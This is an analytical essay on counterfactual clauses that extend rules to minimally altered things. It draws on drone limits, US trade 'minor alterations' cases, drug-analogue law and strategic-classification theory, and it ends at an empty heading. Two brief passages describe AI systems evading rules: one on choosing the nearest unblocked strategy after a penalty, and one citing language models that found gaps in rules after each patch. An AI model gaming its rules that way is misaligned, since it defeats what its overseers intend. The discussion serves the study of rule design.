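# Counterfactual clauses as a defence against small changes made to escape safety rules

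## What a counterfactual clause is and what it is meant to stop

A counterfactual clause extends a rule to things it would cover if not for a small alteration. Such clauses appear in trade, drug, banking and tax law, and closely related provisions appear in export controls on AI chips, DNA order screening and the safety rules that AI developers write for their models. They are used because anyone who can read a rule with a precise boundary can also work out how little they would have to change to fall outside it.

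Suppose a town bans drones of 250 grams or more from its parks because heavy drones injure people when they fall. The maker of a 260-gram drone thins the casing to bring the next version down to 249 grams. The new drone flies as fast and as high as the old one, and at the same speed it hits with about 4 per cent less energy, since impact energy is proportional to mass. It is almost as dangerous, but the ban no longer applies. The maker has made a *minimal edit*, the smallest change that moves a thing outside a rule while keeping what made it worth regulating.

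Real drone makers design their products to weigh just under a legal limit. The trade site DroneDJ (2025) notes that the Chinese company DJI has sold 249-gram camera drones since 2019, and that the legal cutoff in many countries is 250 grams. In the United States, recreational flyers don't have to register drones lighter than that. Designing so close to the limit leaves little room for added weight. According to an insider quoted by DroneXL (2025), new propellers and a better speaker added about four grams to one recent model late in its design, and the drone, marketed at 249.9 grams, came out at 252 or 253.

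Nobody in that story cheated. Regulators chose to exempt lighter drones, and the company built lighter drones. In *Superior Oil v. Mississippi* (1930), a US Supreme Court case about a tax on petrol, Justice Holmes wrote that the very meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can", and treated the seller's wish to escape the tax as immaterial. If the town dislikes the 249-gram drone, it needs different text rather than an argument about the maker's motive.

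Even a gap of a few grams can matter, because people change their products to fit it. Before the ban, the gap may well be too small to bother with, since few drones happen to weigh between 240 and 249 grams. But Levmore (1999), in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, repeats the tax scholar David Weisbach's observation that the uncommon becomes common once taxpayers adapt, so a slightly underinclusive rule ends up grossly underinclusive.

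Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, have described the same pattern. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a system that ranks some action X highest. Its designers add a penalty P meant to exclude X and everything like it, and the system then chooses X′, the most similar action that does not trigger P. The article gives two conditions for expecting this: the system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, and the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all of X's neighbours. Weight in grams meets the second condition, but noughts and crosses does not, because a player forbidden the centre square has no almost-centre square to play instead.

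### Two forms of the clause, and some things that resemble it

The town could add an *open similarity clause* to its ban: "This also applies to any drone substantially similar to one of 250 grams or more." This is a counterfactual clause that leaves someone to judge case by case what counts as "small" or "similar". Or the town could add a *named-alteration clause*, which states exactly which difference to ignore: "A drone counts as weighing 250 grams or more if it would do so with its propeller guards fitted." The named form is easy to apply but doesn't cover a thinner casing. The open form may or may not cover it; litigation over steel wire rod in the United States has depended on how far a clause about "minor alterations" can extend beyond a stated measurement.

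Either kind of clause needs a *baseline*, which is the listed item or hypothetical course of events against which we compare the altered thing. For the similarity clause, the baseline is another drone that the ban plainly covers. For the guards clause, it is the same drone as it would be with its guards on. A regulator can sometimes achieve part of the same effect by defining the measured quantity carefully. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, includes payload in the 250-gram limit for drones without a class label, so a drone that is under the limit on its own can exceed it when carrying something.

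Usually only the regulator can invoke such a clause, not the person being regulated. The owner of a 251-gram drone cannot escape the rule by arguing that it would weigh 249 grams without a heavy sticker. Levmore discusses this asymmetry in tax law, where the government may treat a company's buy-back of shares as "really" a dividend, but a company that paid a dividend may not normally claim afterwards that it was really a buy-back. He does not find the asymmetry suspect. Airlines have similarly one-sided terms, which most passengers accept. They give away the seats of late passengers but owe nothing when the aircraft is late.

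Counterfactual clauses are easily confused with other devices that also stretch a rule. One is a *purpose test*, which covers whatever the reason for the rule covers, regardless of how close it is to a listed item. If the town banned "any drone that could injure someone below", the ban might cover a 150-gram racing drone with metal blades, which is well under the 250-gram limit, and might allow a 300-gram craft made of soft foam. Many tax scholars favour reading statutes by their purpose to stop shelters that comply with the letter of the code. Choi (2022), in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law*, argues that this is not enough. He writes that purposivists usually look for the specific purpose of a provision and fall back on "general principles" of tax law when they find none. If the town never recorded why it picked 250 grams, anyone interpreting its ban by purpose would be in a similar position.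 A counterfactual clause seems to require less, only that the new thing be close to an old one. In practice, applying the open form tends to involve purpose as well, because it is hard to say which similarities matter without some idea of what the ban is for.

A *catch-all power* lets an official ban any drone the official thinks unsafe, without comparing it to a baseline. A longer list names more models, but a small change can still put a drone outside each entry, and the list always lags behind the models on sale.

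The remaining option is a lower threshold, which regulators have used for drones. Since 1 January 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority has required a theory test for drones over 100 grams, down from 250, and the European Union's action plan of February 2026 proposes 100 grams for registration, according to DroneXL's *Best Drones Under 250 Grams*. The British authority gave its reasons as clarity and safe growth, not closing a loophole, but the change gives some idea of how many people a lower threshold can affect. Digital Watch's *New drone rules to affect UK hobby flyers* puts the regulators' estimate at up to 500,000. A lower threshold applies to drones that were always light as well as those whose makers reduced their weight to escape the rules.

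### The extended rule as a set

A little notation makes it plain what the clause can and cannot do. Let R be the set of listed things. Let d be a *distance measure*, a method that gives for any two things x and y a number d(x, y) saying how far apart they are. Let ε be the *margin*, the largest distance from a listed item at which the clause still applies. The extended rule then covers

every x for which some y in R has d(x, y) ≤ ε.

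For the town, R is every drone of 250 grams or more, and d can be the difference in weight. Suppose ε is 10 grams. The extended ban then covers the 249-gram drone, which is one gram from a listed drone, and everything else down to 240 grams, but not a drone of 239 grams. The extended set still has an edge, and a maker can build a drone just outside it. This is *boundary shift*. Makers do design around such limits. Japan's limit was once 200 grams, and First Quadcopter, a hobby site, describes a 199-gram version of DJI's small drone for the Japanese market. Repeating the extension doesn't solve the problem, because 25 extensions of 10 grams would bring the limit to zero and ban every drone.

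When d measures only weight and ε is fixed, the clause is equivalent to lowering the threshold to 240 grams. It differs from a lower threshold only when d includes more than one feature. For example, let R be the set of models on sale that weigh 250 grams or more, and let d include motors, speed and frame as well as weight. A 245-gram copy of the popular 260-gram model is then close to R, but a slow 245-gram drone made of soft foam may be far from every model in R, in which case the clause does not cover it. The named-alteration clause fits the same form if ε is zero and d is zero when two drones differ only in their propeller guards and infinite when they differ in anything else. An open similarity clause leaves both d and ε unstated. This analysis assumes that a sound distance measure is available, but finding one has proved hard for images and AI models.

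Extending a rule is still useful, even though every extension has an edge, because getting past the edge has a cost. The theory comes from machine learning, where a *classifier* is a procedure that gives each input a label, such as "accept" or "reject". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" may then alter his input. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains him 2, and he alters his input only if the change costs less than 2. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) states more generally that people alter their features, without altering what they truly are, only when the cost is less than the gain.

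Suppose escaping the ban is worth £30 to a drone's owner, and each gram trimmed costs £2 in battery life. Nobody will trim 15 grams or more. With the limit at 250 grams, every drone under 265 escapes. A ten-gram margin lowers the limit to 240, but drones under 255 still escape. A 15-gram margin lowers it to 235, and a drone that began at 250 would have to lose more than 15 grams, which is no longer worth it. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove the general version for linear rules with costs that add up feature by feature. If the rule-maker shifts the published line by the largest move worth making, the decisions after everyone has responded are exactly those the old line would have given had nobody moved.

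So the margin works when a change larger than ε would make the evader lose what they wanted. Hardt and colleagues' experiments on review spam give a good example. A spammer can easily reword a message, but if the message exists to carry a link to malware, removing the link defeats the point of sending it. Light drones are a weaker example. First Quadcopter complained around 2020 that drones under 250 grams coped badly with wind and had no advanced obstacle avoidance. These were real drawbacks, but people still bought the drones.

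Moving the line also affects drones the town never meant to ban. The owner of one that always weighed 245 grams now has to remove slightly more than ten grams, at a cost of about £20, to fly it where it flew before. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the "social burden" as the average of such costs across everyone who deserved to pass. They prove that whenever moving the line makes classification more accurate under gaming, the social burden rises too. They think the right line often lies between the original one and the one that best defeats gaming.

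Another reason for a smaller margin, for drones in particular, is that a lighter drone is a little safer. Shrivastava and colleagues study changes that improve the thing itself as well as its score. They show that when the rule uses a single feature, the best line is no lower than the naive one and no higher than the one designed for pure gaming. All of these results assume that the rule-maker knows roughly how hard it is for people to change what the rule measures. Knowing this roughly was enough to beat a standard classifier in the spam experiments, but a town council may not know even that much.

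Classifiers that learn from data have the same weakness. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would see no important change. In a standard example, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat, and the classifier labels it as a dog.

### Rules, standards and when the answer comes

Lawyers have long discussed the choice between these two forms of clause as one between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by timing. The lawmaker gives a *rule* its content before people act ("no drones of 250 grams or more"), while a court or official gives a *standard* its content afterwards ("no dangerous drones"). A rule takes a lot of work to write, because someone has to find out in advance what the right figure is. A standard is easy to write but hard to apply, both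 for the court and for everyone who has to guess beforehand what the court will decide.

Whether the rule or the standard is cheaper overall depends on how often the conduct occurs. Suppose the tests behind the 250-gram figure cost the town £40,000, and each dispute over what is "dangerous" costs £200 more to settle than weighing a drone. The rule recovers its cost after 200 disputes, so the standard is cheaper for conduct that occurs only twice a decade.

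An open similarity clause adds a standard to the end of a rule. The town can handle ordinary drones easily under the rule and apply the standard only to unusual ones. This seems sensible while minimal edits are rare. But if Levmore and Weisbach are right, they do not stay rare, and once every maker sells a 249-gram model, the town has to judge the same question case by case, again and again. It would do better to write the answer into a named-alteration clause, which can be as detailed as the town likes and still be a rule. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how precise a law is from when its content is set. Levmore observes that judges do something similar in tax cases, turning a vague statute into partial rules as they decide disputes. However, the new clause also has a definite boundary, which makers can read and design around.

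A common complaint about counterfactual clauses is *vagueness*. A rule is vague if it doesn't tell people in advance what it covers, or doesn't constrain those who enforce it. The owner of a 244-gram drone cannot tell whether it is "substantially similar" to a banned one, and a park warden can stop teenagers but let a councillor through. In the United States, a criminal law can be unconstitutional for vagueness. Legislators sometimes reduce the problem with a *knowledge requirement*, which makes people liable only if they knew certain facts about the thing or knew that it was controlled.

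*Over-inclusion* means covering harmless things that are close to the listed ones, as a plain 240-gram limit covers the foam drone. Reducing vagueness can easily make over-inclusion worse, and vice versa. For example, a fixed margin in grams is clear but bans the foam drone. An open clause lets a judge excuse it, but nobody knows beforehand whether the judge will.

Uncertainty also deters people from harmless conduct, and these cases never reach a court. Levmore imagines a motorist who faces a huge penalty at 56 miles per hour and none at 55. If she does not trust her speedometer, she may drive at 45. The effect weakens when the instruments are accurate or the penalty rises gradually. But an open similarity clause gives drone owners only a rough idea of where the limit is, so some owners of harmless drones will leave them at home.

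Levmore also raises the idea of keeping the exact line secret. The government would announce that a tax rate applies to assets held for some period between three months and five years, and reveal the period only after the year has ended. People then couldn't adjust how long they hold an asset to fit the rule. Hardt and colleagues doubt that such secrecy lasts, since details leak and outsiders can infer a classifier's line from its decisions.

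To understand a particular clause, one needs to know which changes it treats as small, such as a gram of weight, a casing or a set of propeller guards. One also needs to know whether it compares the drone with a model already on the list or with the same drone as it would otherwise have been. The remaining questions are whether the owner, the warden or a judge decides, and whether the owner learns the answer before or after the flight.

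## Steel wire rod and the "minor alterations" rule in US trade law

An antidumping order imposes an extra duty on a described class of imports that foreign producers sell in the United States at unfairly low prices. Before the Department of Commerce issues the order, it must find that the prices are unfairly low, and the International Trade Commission, a separate body, must find that the imports materially injure an American industry.

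The order has to describe the goods, often by a measurement. Producers abroad then have every reason to change their goods just enough to fall outside the description, as Judge Baker observed in *Green Garden Produce, LLC v. United States* (2026). In 1988 Congress enacted a counterfactual clause to deal with this, section 781(c) of the Tariff Act of 1930 (19 U.S.C. 1677j(c)). Under this section, the goods subject to an order "shall include articles altered in form or appearance in minor respects", even if the altered goods belong under a different tariff heading. The section doesn't define "minor", so this is an open similarity clause. Altered goods stay outside the order, however, if Commerce decides that it would be "unnecessary" to include them.

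Judge Goldberg (2013), in *Deacero S.A. de C.V. v. United States*, quotes committee reports explaining what Congress intended. In a 1987 report, a Senate committee complained about a case on portable typewriters from Japan, in which Commerce had treated models with an added calculator or memory as outside an existing order. A House committee gave two more examples, steel sheet rolled an extra time before export and cookware with a fire-resistant coating.

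Commerce takes its test for "minor" from the Senate report. It compares the altered goods with the covered ones on five factors:

1. their overall physical characteristics;
2. what the final users expect of them;
3. what people use them for;
4. the channels through which sellers market them;
5. the cost of the alteration relative to the total value of the import.

Commerce can also consider factors outside this list. It has looked at the timing and quantity of the imports and whether the altered product was already on the market before the order.

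### Deacero's 4.75 mm rod

Wire rod is hot-rolled steel with a round cross-section, sold in coils and used to make wire. In August 2001 American producers asked for duties on rod from Mexico and several other countries, and proposed a minimum diameter of 5.00 mm. They noted in their petition that most industrial rod was 5.5 mm in diameter, and that this was also the smallest size that mills rolled in significant commercial quantities. The proposed minimum was half a millimetre below that size. Commerce adopted it, and the order of October 2002 covered rod of 5.00 mm or more but less than 19.00 mm.

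Deacero, a Mexican steel company, faced a duty of 20.11 per cent under the order. At that rate, an exporter gains from any alteration that escapes the duty and costs less than about a fifth of the value of the goods. Under the fifth factor, a low cost suggests that an alteration is minor. This counts against the most tempting alterations, but one costing 15 per cent of the goods' value would still have been worth making and would have looked less minor. Deacero invested in making 4.75 mm rod and exported it to the United States. This rod was 5 per cent thinner than rod at the 5.00 mm limit and contained about 10 per cent less steel per metre. The difference of 0.25 mm was smaller than the 0.40 mm by which the industry standard allows rod to vary from its stated size.

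In February 2011 American producers asked Commerce to act. Commerce accepted that the order's wording, which referred to actual diameter, did not cover the rod, so it opened a minor alterations inquiry instead. In September 2012 it found that Deacero's rod between 4.75 and 5.00 mm was circumventing the order. According to SteelOrbis' *US rules against Deacero in small diameter wire rod case*, the finding did not extend to another Mexican producer, Ternium, which had shipped no rod of that size. The finding took effect from 8 June 2011, the day Commerce published notice of the inquiry, so it did not affect what Deacero had sold before then.

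Deacero went to the US Court of International Trade, which hears challenges to these findings. In September 2013 Goldberg told Commerce to reconsider. Commerce reversed itself under protest in January 2014, saying that the ruling left it no alternative. Goldberg sent the case back again because Commerce had wrongly read his ruling as making binding findings of fact. He asked whether it wanted to revisit its finding that such thin rod had been commercially available before the order. Commerce declined, and in December 2014 he upheld its new decision that the rod was free of the duty. The American producers and the government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. In April 2016 a panel of three judges reversed the trade court and held that Commerce had been right the first time (Reyna 2016).

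The rod was covered in 2012, not covered in 2014 and covered again in 2016, although neither the rod nor the statute had changed. Nobody treated the case as one about criminal vagueness, because the penalty was a duty rather than prison, but Deacero could hardly have predicted which answer would stand.

### Can a drafter who chose 5.00 mm reach below it?

The two courts disagreed about what it means for an order to leave a product out. Both started from *Wheatland Tube* (1998), a Federal Circuit case about an order on standard steel pipe. The order expressly excluded pipe certified on entry as line pipe, the kind used for oil and gas. When exporters began selling line pipe for standard uses, American producers asked for a minor alterations inquiry. Commerce refused, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal. It said section 781(c) doesn't apply to products "unequivocally excluded from the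 order in the first place", because otherwise Commerce could put duties on goods that the Trade Commission had deliberately been told to leave out of its injury study.

Read broadly, that rule would leave the clause with no effect, since every altered product falls outside the order's wording. The Federal Circuit had already narrowed the rule in *Nippon Steel* (2000). Japanese mills had added traces of boron to carbon steel, and a boron content of 0.0008 per cent was enough to make it "other alloy steel", which the order did not cover. The court allowed the inquiry to continue, distinguishing a slightly altered version of an existing product from the two well-known products in *Wheatland*.

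In his last ruling, Goldberg tried to reconcile the two cases by asking what the drafters knew. On his reading, the clause cannot cover a product that Commerce knew was on the market when it wrote the order but left out. Commerce had found that by 1998 a Japanese company, Kawasaki Steel, was commercially operating a mill that could roll rod as thin as 4.2 mm. The American producers could have asked for a lower limit, or for none, but they chose 5.00 mm. Goldberg thought it unfair to let them "rewrite the Order" after Deacero had spent money making rod it reasonably believed was duty-free.

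Goldberg (2014), in *Deacero S.A.P.I. de C.V. v. United States*, also objected to the five factors. He imagined an order on blue shirts from Mexico whose drafters knew about red shirts and did not mention them. The five factors would show that red and blue shirts are almost identical apart from their colour, but colour is the feature the drafters chose to separate the shirts they wanted to cover from the rest.

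This is a serious problem for any open similarity clause. If the decision-maker gives no special weight to the feature that the rule uses to draw its line, nearly every minimal edit will count as minor, because it changes little besides that feature. If the decision-maker treats a change in that feature as important because the rule is about it, no such edit will ever count as minor. Commerce accused Goldberg of the second mistake, complaining that he had invented a "fundamental focus" test. He denied it and said that the order's use of diameter mattered only as evidence of what the drafters meant to leave out.

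Reyna reasoned that a range of sizes always leaves out everything beyond its ends, so if a range counted as an express exclusion, section 781(c) could never apply to a size limit. The rod order listed express exclusions, including stainless steel and tool steel, and thin rod was not among them. It also didn't matter to him that someone in Japan could make thin rod, because Japan was not under investigation. The smallest rod that producers in the investigated countries were making at the time was 5.5 mm.

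I think Reyna has the better of the argument about the text, though

 he left one of Goldberg's points unanswered. American producers normally avoid describing the goods too broadly, because a broad description makes it harder to show injury. If they can stretch the order later, they have a reason to describe the goods narrowly, win the injury finding and then use section 781(c) to cover the rest. A minor alterations inquiry is also the only kind of circumvention inquiry in which Commerce need not consult the Trade Commission, so nobody checks whether the added goods do any harm.

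The worry seems weak in this case. If no mill in the investigated countries made rod thinner than 5.5 mm, a limit of 4.75 mm would have added no imports to the Commission's figures, and the producers gained nothing by leaving thin rod out. But the same fact also supports Deacero's position, because the producers could have set a lower limit without losing anything.

Reyna's ruling is also narrower than it may look. The court asked only whether Commerce had "substantial evidence" for its finding, meaning enough for a reasonable mind to accept, and did not hold that a quarter of a millimetre is always minor. It did settle that a numerical limit alone does not protect an exporter. An express exclusion would protect one, but the American producers who propose the wording have little reason to include it.

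### The comparison with patents

The Federal Circuit also hears patent appeals, and patent law has its own counterfactual clause. Under the *doctrine of equivalents*, a patent holder can sue over a product that falls outside the literal words of the patent if it differs from the invention only in insubstantial ways. The doctrine is harder to apply when the patent holder chose those words to get the patent. Applicants often narrow their claims after an examiner objects, and later want the broader coverage back when a rival designs around the narrower version.

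In *Festo* (2002), the amended patent on a magnetic device required a pair of sealing rings, and a competitor used a single two-way ring. The Supreme Court held that when an applicant narrows a claim to obtain a patent, courts should presume that the applicant gave up everything between the old wording and the new. The patent holder can overcome this presumption by showing that the substitute was unforeseeable at the time of the amendment, that the reason for the amendment was only tangentially related to the substitute, or that for some other reason no one could reasonably have expected the applicant to describe it.

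Goldberg reasoned similarly about wire rod, stressing that the American producers were sophisticated companies and that thinner rod was clearly foreseeable. However, the producers had not claimed 4.75 mm rod and then given it up, as *Festo*'s rule requires. *Wheatland* is a better match, because the American producer in that case had argued for excluding line pipe, knowing that buyers could use it as standard pipe. One can therefore accept *Festo* and still think that Reyna was right about Deacero.

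### The second round

Reyna's ruling restored a finding that covered rod down to 4.75 mm. In October 2017, about a year and a half later, the American steel company Nucor asked Commerce to address Deacero's rod thinner than that.

The Department of Commerce's *Carbon and Certain Alloy Steel Wire Rod From Mexico* (2018), the notice that opened the new inquiry, records a dispute over whether to include rod thinner than 4.4 mm. Nucor wanted Commerce to cover Deacero's rod whatever its diameter, and after a telephone call with officials it sent further material to support including the thinner rod. Deacero objected. Commerce opened the inquiry on all rod under 4.75 mm.

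In March 2019, the Department of Commerce's final decision, *Carbon and Certain Alloy Steel Wire Rod from Mexico* (2019), found that all of Deacero's rod under 4.75 mm was a minor alteration if it otherwise met the order's description. The decision set no lower limit. One disputed issue was whether Commerce could include rod under 4.4 mm to prevent future circumvention, and Commerce included it. The duty applied to rod entering the country from 7 February 2018, the day the notice of the inquiry appeared.

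This is good evidence of boundary shift. The order covered rod down to 5.00 mm, and Deacero sold rod of 4.75 mm. After Commerce extended the order to 4.75 mm, American producers were soon complaining about even thinner rod from Deacero. The cause is somewhat uncertain, because Commerce doesn't state in its notices when or why Deacero first shipped the thinner rod, and Deacero had maintained in the first case that it had legitimate commercial reasons for making 4.75 mm rod. Still, the duty very likely played some part.

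The first finding set the margin ε at 0.25 mm, and the second stopped using a fixed margin for thin rod. Deacero could no longer escape the order by making its rod thinner, but the order now covered rod far thinner than anything in the original investigation. The order's description still has other limits that a product could fall just outside, and the decision named only one producer.

Commerce took 19 months from the first request to its first finding, and the courts took another three and a half years to settle the matter. The second round took a little over 16 months from request to finding. By then, eight years had passed since the first request and more than 16 years since the order. Because the duty applies only from the start of each inquiry, a producer can profit from an alteration even if it expects to lose eventually. But retooling a mill costs money, and the faster Commerce responds,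 the less time the producer has to earn it back.

In a later dispute involving Deacero, Commerce widened a definition before its inquiry was over. The dispute arose under a different provision, which covers foreign parts assembled in the United States, and concerned wire for the steel strand that strengthens concrete. According to the Court of International Trade, Commerce first defined the wire as containing 0.78 to 0.85 per cent carbon. Deacero then reported that some of its wire for the same kind of strand would not meet that definition, and Commerce lowered the minimum to 0.60 per cent. This was much quicker than starting a second inquiry, but the definition changed while the company was answering questions about it.

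Repeated patching has a parallel in AI research. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), language models kept finding gaps in rules after each patch to the wording.

### Electrodes and garlic

A dispute over graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces, raised the same question about a size limit. A 2009 order covered Chinese electrodes up to 16 inches in diameter. The American producers had told the Trade Commission that small and large electrodes differed markedly, and the Commission had found "a clear dividing line" between them. The same producers later asked Commerce to extend the order to electrodes between 16 and 18 inches. In 2013 Commerce found that 17-inch electrodes from one Chinese group, Jilin Carbon, were a minor alteration.

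In *Ceramark Technology, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Pogue (2014) sent the finding back to Commerce. He accepted the five factors as a method, but held that Commerce had failed to consider whether 17-inch electrodes were already on sale before the order, how important diameter was to the product, and why everyone involved had chosen 16 inches. He noted that an *alternate* product is not necessarily an *altered* one. *Commerce Gets Chinese Electrode Duty Battle Tossed* (Sharp, 2015) reports that the trade court eventually sided with Commerce in May 2015.

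The American authorities have since begun a new investigation of large-diameter electrodes from China, according to a customs message of July 2026 reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026). The investigation leaves out Jilin Carbon's 17-inch electrodes because the old order already covers them. Goldberg had told the rod producers to take the same route and file a new petition if thin rod was hurting them. A new petition takes longer to bring relief, but it requires the Trade Commission to examine whether the additional goods cause injury.

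The most recent of these rulings, Baker's of May 2026, is about garlic. A 1994 order covers Chinese garlic, whole or in cloves, but not garlic "prepared or preserved by the addition of other ingredients". Green Garden imports frozen chunks coated with citric acid. Its large chunks are three-quarters of a clove with the ends cut off, and its small ones are a quarter of a large chunk. Commerce ruled that the chunks were outside the order because they were smaller than whole cloves. On the same day, it opened an inquiry into whether cutting up the cloves was a minor alteration, and it decided that it was. Unlike the rod findings, this one applied to producers throughout China.

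Baker sent the decision back to Commerce, which had ignored evidence that the citric acid was a preservative. That evidence might bring the garlic chunks within the order's exception, and the minor alterations clause cannot cover products that the order expressly excludes. Commerce had also ignored a Trade Commission report indicating that whether garlic is cut matters for some uses.

Baker also found that Commerce had used the wrong baseline when it applied the fifth factor. Two Chinese exporters had said that dicing would add about 20 per cent to the cost if they used the same grade of garlic as in their whole cloves. In practice they diced cheaper garlic, so the diced product cost less than whole cloves, and Commerce concluded that dicing added no value. But the order covers every grade of garlic, and Baker held that Commerce should have compared the diced garlic with whole cloves of the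 same low grade. Suppose a good clove costs 100 cents, a poor one costs 80, and dicing the poor one adds 16. The diced clove then costs 96 cents, which is less than the good clove but a fifth more than the poor one cost whole. Baker left it to Commerce to decide whether an increase of that size is minor.

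## Drug analogues and the "substantially similar" test

An importer who loses a minor alterations case pays a duty, but a drug seller can go to prison for twenty years under an American clause that leaves the meaning of "similar" just as open.

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 places named drugs in five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A chemist can slightly alter a listed drug and sell the result as an unlisted one, and listing the new drug takes time. Logan (1996) explains in *United States v. Carlson*, an appeal ruling on a large MDMA ring, that dealers made MDMA (ecstasy) in the early 1980s because it affected users much as a listed drug did and was not yet listed itself. Listing it took about four years. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) proposed to list it in 1984, and a judge heard 33 witnesses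 over nine days. An appeal court threw out the resulting rule in 1987, and its replacement took effect only in March 1988.

MDMA was one of the reasons Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, or Analogue Act, which took effect in October 1986. The new clause was soon applied to MDMA itself. Logan held that when the DEA's rule was struck down, MDMA automatically became an analogue of the older drug, so people who made it while no valid rule was in place could still be prosecuted.

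### Structure, effect and consumption

The Act covers a substance whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. The substance must also have a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to or greater than that of such a drug, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law then treats the substance as a Schedule I drug, but only "to the extent intended for human consumption". This is an open similarity clause, and Congress gave juries no list of factors comparable to the five that Commerce uses for minor alterations.

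The consumption condition protects people who use these chemicals as solvents or to grow crystals. Sellers have also tried to use it by printing "not for human consumption" on the packet. This seldom helps them, because the test is what the seller intends, and a jury can infer intent from the price. One company sold its product as potpourri at about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri.

Lawyers have argued over whether the government must show both similar structure and similar effect, or only one of them. The definition lists its parts in separate clauses with an "or" before the last, and its grammar allows either reading. In the case that reached the Second Circuit as *United States v. Roberts*, prosecutors argued that one was enough. On that reading, flour would be an analogue if a dealer passed it off as cocaine. The trial judge disagreed and required both, as most courts have. The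 Supreme Court has only assumed that both are necessary, because the government conceded the point. The other reading still appears in places, such as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. McCray and Criminal Sentences for Fentanyl Analogue Offenses* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress that joins structure and effect with an "or".

The Act combines two devices by requiring similarity in both structure and effect. The structural requirement is a counterfactual clause, since it depends on how close the substance is to a listed one. The effect requirement is closer to a purpose test, because the listed drug was banned for its effect. Each requirement limits the other. Coffee is a stimulant, but its effect is irrelevant if its structure does not resemble that of a listed drug. A harmless chemical with a similar structure to a listed drug stays legal as long as nobody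 sells it as a drug.

The two parts of the test can also have different baselines. A substance can be an analogue if its structure is substantially similar to that of one drug in Schedule I or II and its effect is substantially similar to or greater than that of another. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Demott* (2018), three men had imported two unlisted stimulants from China, and the government compared the structure of these drugs with one listed drug and their effect with another, MDMA. The defendants called this a hybrid theory that showed how vague the Act was. The court replied that nothing in the Act requires the two listed drugs to be the same. This is a fair reading of the text, but it covers more substances than a single baseline would, and a seller checking a product has to compare it with every drug in both schedules twice, once for structure and once for effect.

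### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Supreme Court stated the constitutional test for vagueness in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). A criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot understand what it prohibits, or if it leaves police, prosecutors and juries to follow their own preferences. A defendant can argue that a law is vague in every application or only *as applied* to what he or she did. Nearly all challenges to the Analogue Act have been of the second type.

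One vagueness challenge to the federal Analogue Act succeeded in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), before a federal trial court in Colorado. The government conceded that scientists did not agree on whether the drug was similar in structure to a listed one. The court concluded that people would have to guess whether selling it was a crime. It also read the Act as having no knowledge requirement, so people who guessed wrong in good faith could still be convicted.

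Appeal courts have ruled the other way. Logan distinguished *Forbes* because nobody in the MDMA case disputed that the two drugs were similar, and because the defendants plainly knew their legal position, since some of them had moved their laboratory to Mexico when the United States first banned MDMA. *Roberts*, decided in 2004, was a harder case about an industrial solvent that the body converts into a listed sedative. Chemists for the two sides disagreed about whether the structures were similar, and the trial judge reasoned, as in *Forbes*, that a layperson could not be expected to know the answer when the experts could not agree on it.

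The Second Circuit reversed that decision, noting that the two molecules differed by only two atoms and that the solvent turned into the listed drug once someone swallowed it. The court declined to hold that a two-atom difference is always small, since in another case it might change everything that matters about the substance, or that conversion in the body is always enough. But it thought the two facts together made the answer obvious, whatever the experts said. It added that expert disagreement might matter in a less obvious case.

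The trial judge in *Roberts* was also worried about arbitrary enforcement. Ten natural substances seemed about as close in structure to the listed sedative as the solvent was, yet the government had not prosecuted anyone for selling them. The appeal court answered that those substances might well lack the required effect, or might not turn into the drug in the body. So the requirement of similar effect gave prosecutors some guidance even where the structural test gave little.

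The Second Circuit heard a less obvious case, *United States v. Lawton*, in 2019. Brett Lawton's drug resembled a listed one in a diagram of its chemical structure but did not turn into it in the body. He argued that *Roberts* required both. If the court had agreed, "substantially similar" would have had a partly fixed meaning, at least in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The judges said instead that *Roberts* had described an easy case, not a minimum requirement. Following *Demott*, they treated similarity as a question of fact, which a jury may decide on whatever evidence it finds convincing. The court had already observed in *Demott* that many standards in American law depend on matters of degree and are not void for that reason.

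That observation is correct, but treating similarity as a question of fact prevents verdicts from building up into a rule. Levmore notes that judges gradually turn vague tax statutes into partial rules, but a jury gives no reasons and its verdict binds nobody in the next trial. Two juries can therefore hear about the same drug and disagree, and a seller cannot look up the answer even after several prosecutions. In Kaplow's terms, the cost of settling the question never falls, however often it comes up.

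The strongest precedent against the Analogue Act is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned a different statute. The Supreme Court struck down part of the Armed Career Criminal Act, which lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for listed violent crimes or for other crimes posing a similar risk. Later that year, in *United States v. Makkar*, Gorsuch (2015), then a Tenth Circuit appeal judge, pointed out that the Analogue Act is built in much the same way. He called it an "open question" what a substantially similar chemical structure is, and wondered whether courts would be drawn into more and more individual challenges, as they had been with the other statute.

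The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Larson* gave a partial answer in 2018. Under the statute in *Johnson*, judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate how risky it was, whereas under the Analogue Act a jury compares two real substances. The comparison may be difficult, but experts can at least look at the same thing. This is a good reason to think that the Act is less vague than the clause in *Johnson*, but it does not show that the Act is clear enough. Justin Larson had not raised the vagueness argument at trial, so the judges checked only whether the trial court had made an obvious mistake and left open whether the Act is vague in general. By then, no federal appeal court had held the Act unconstitutional.

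### What the seller has to know

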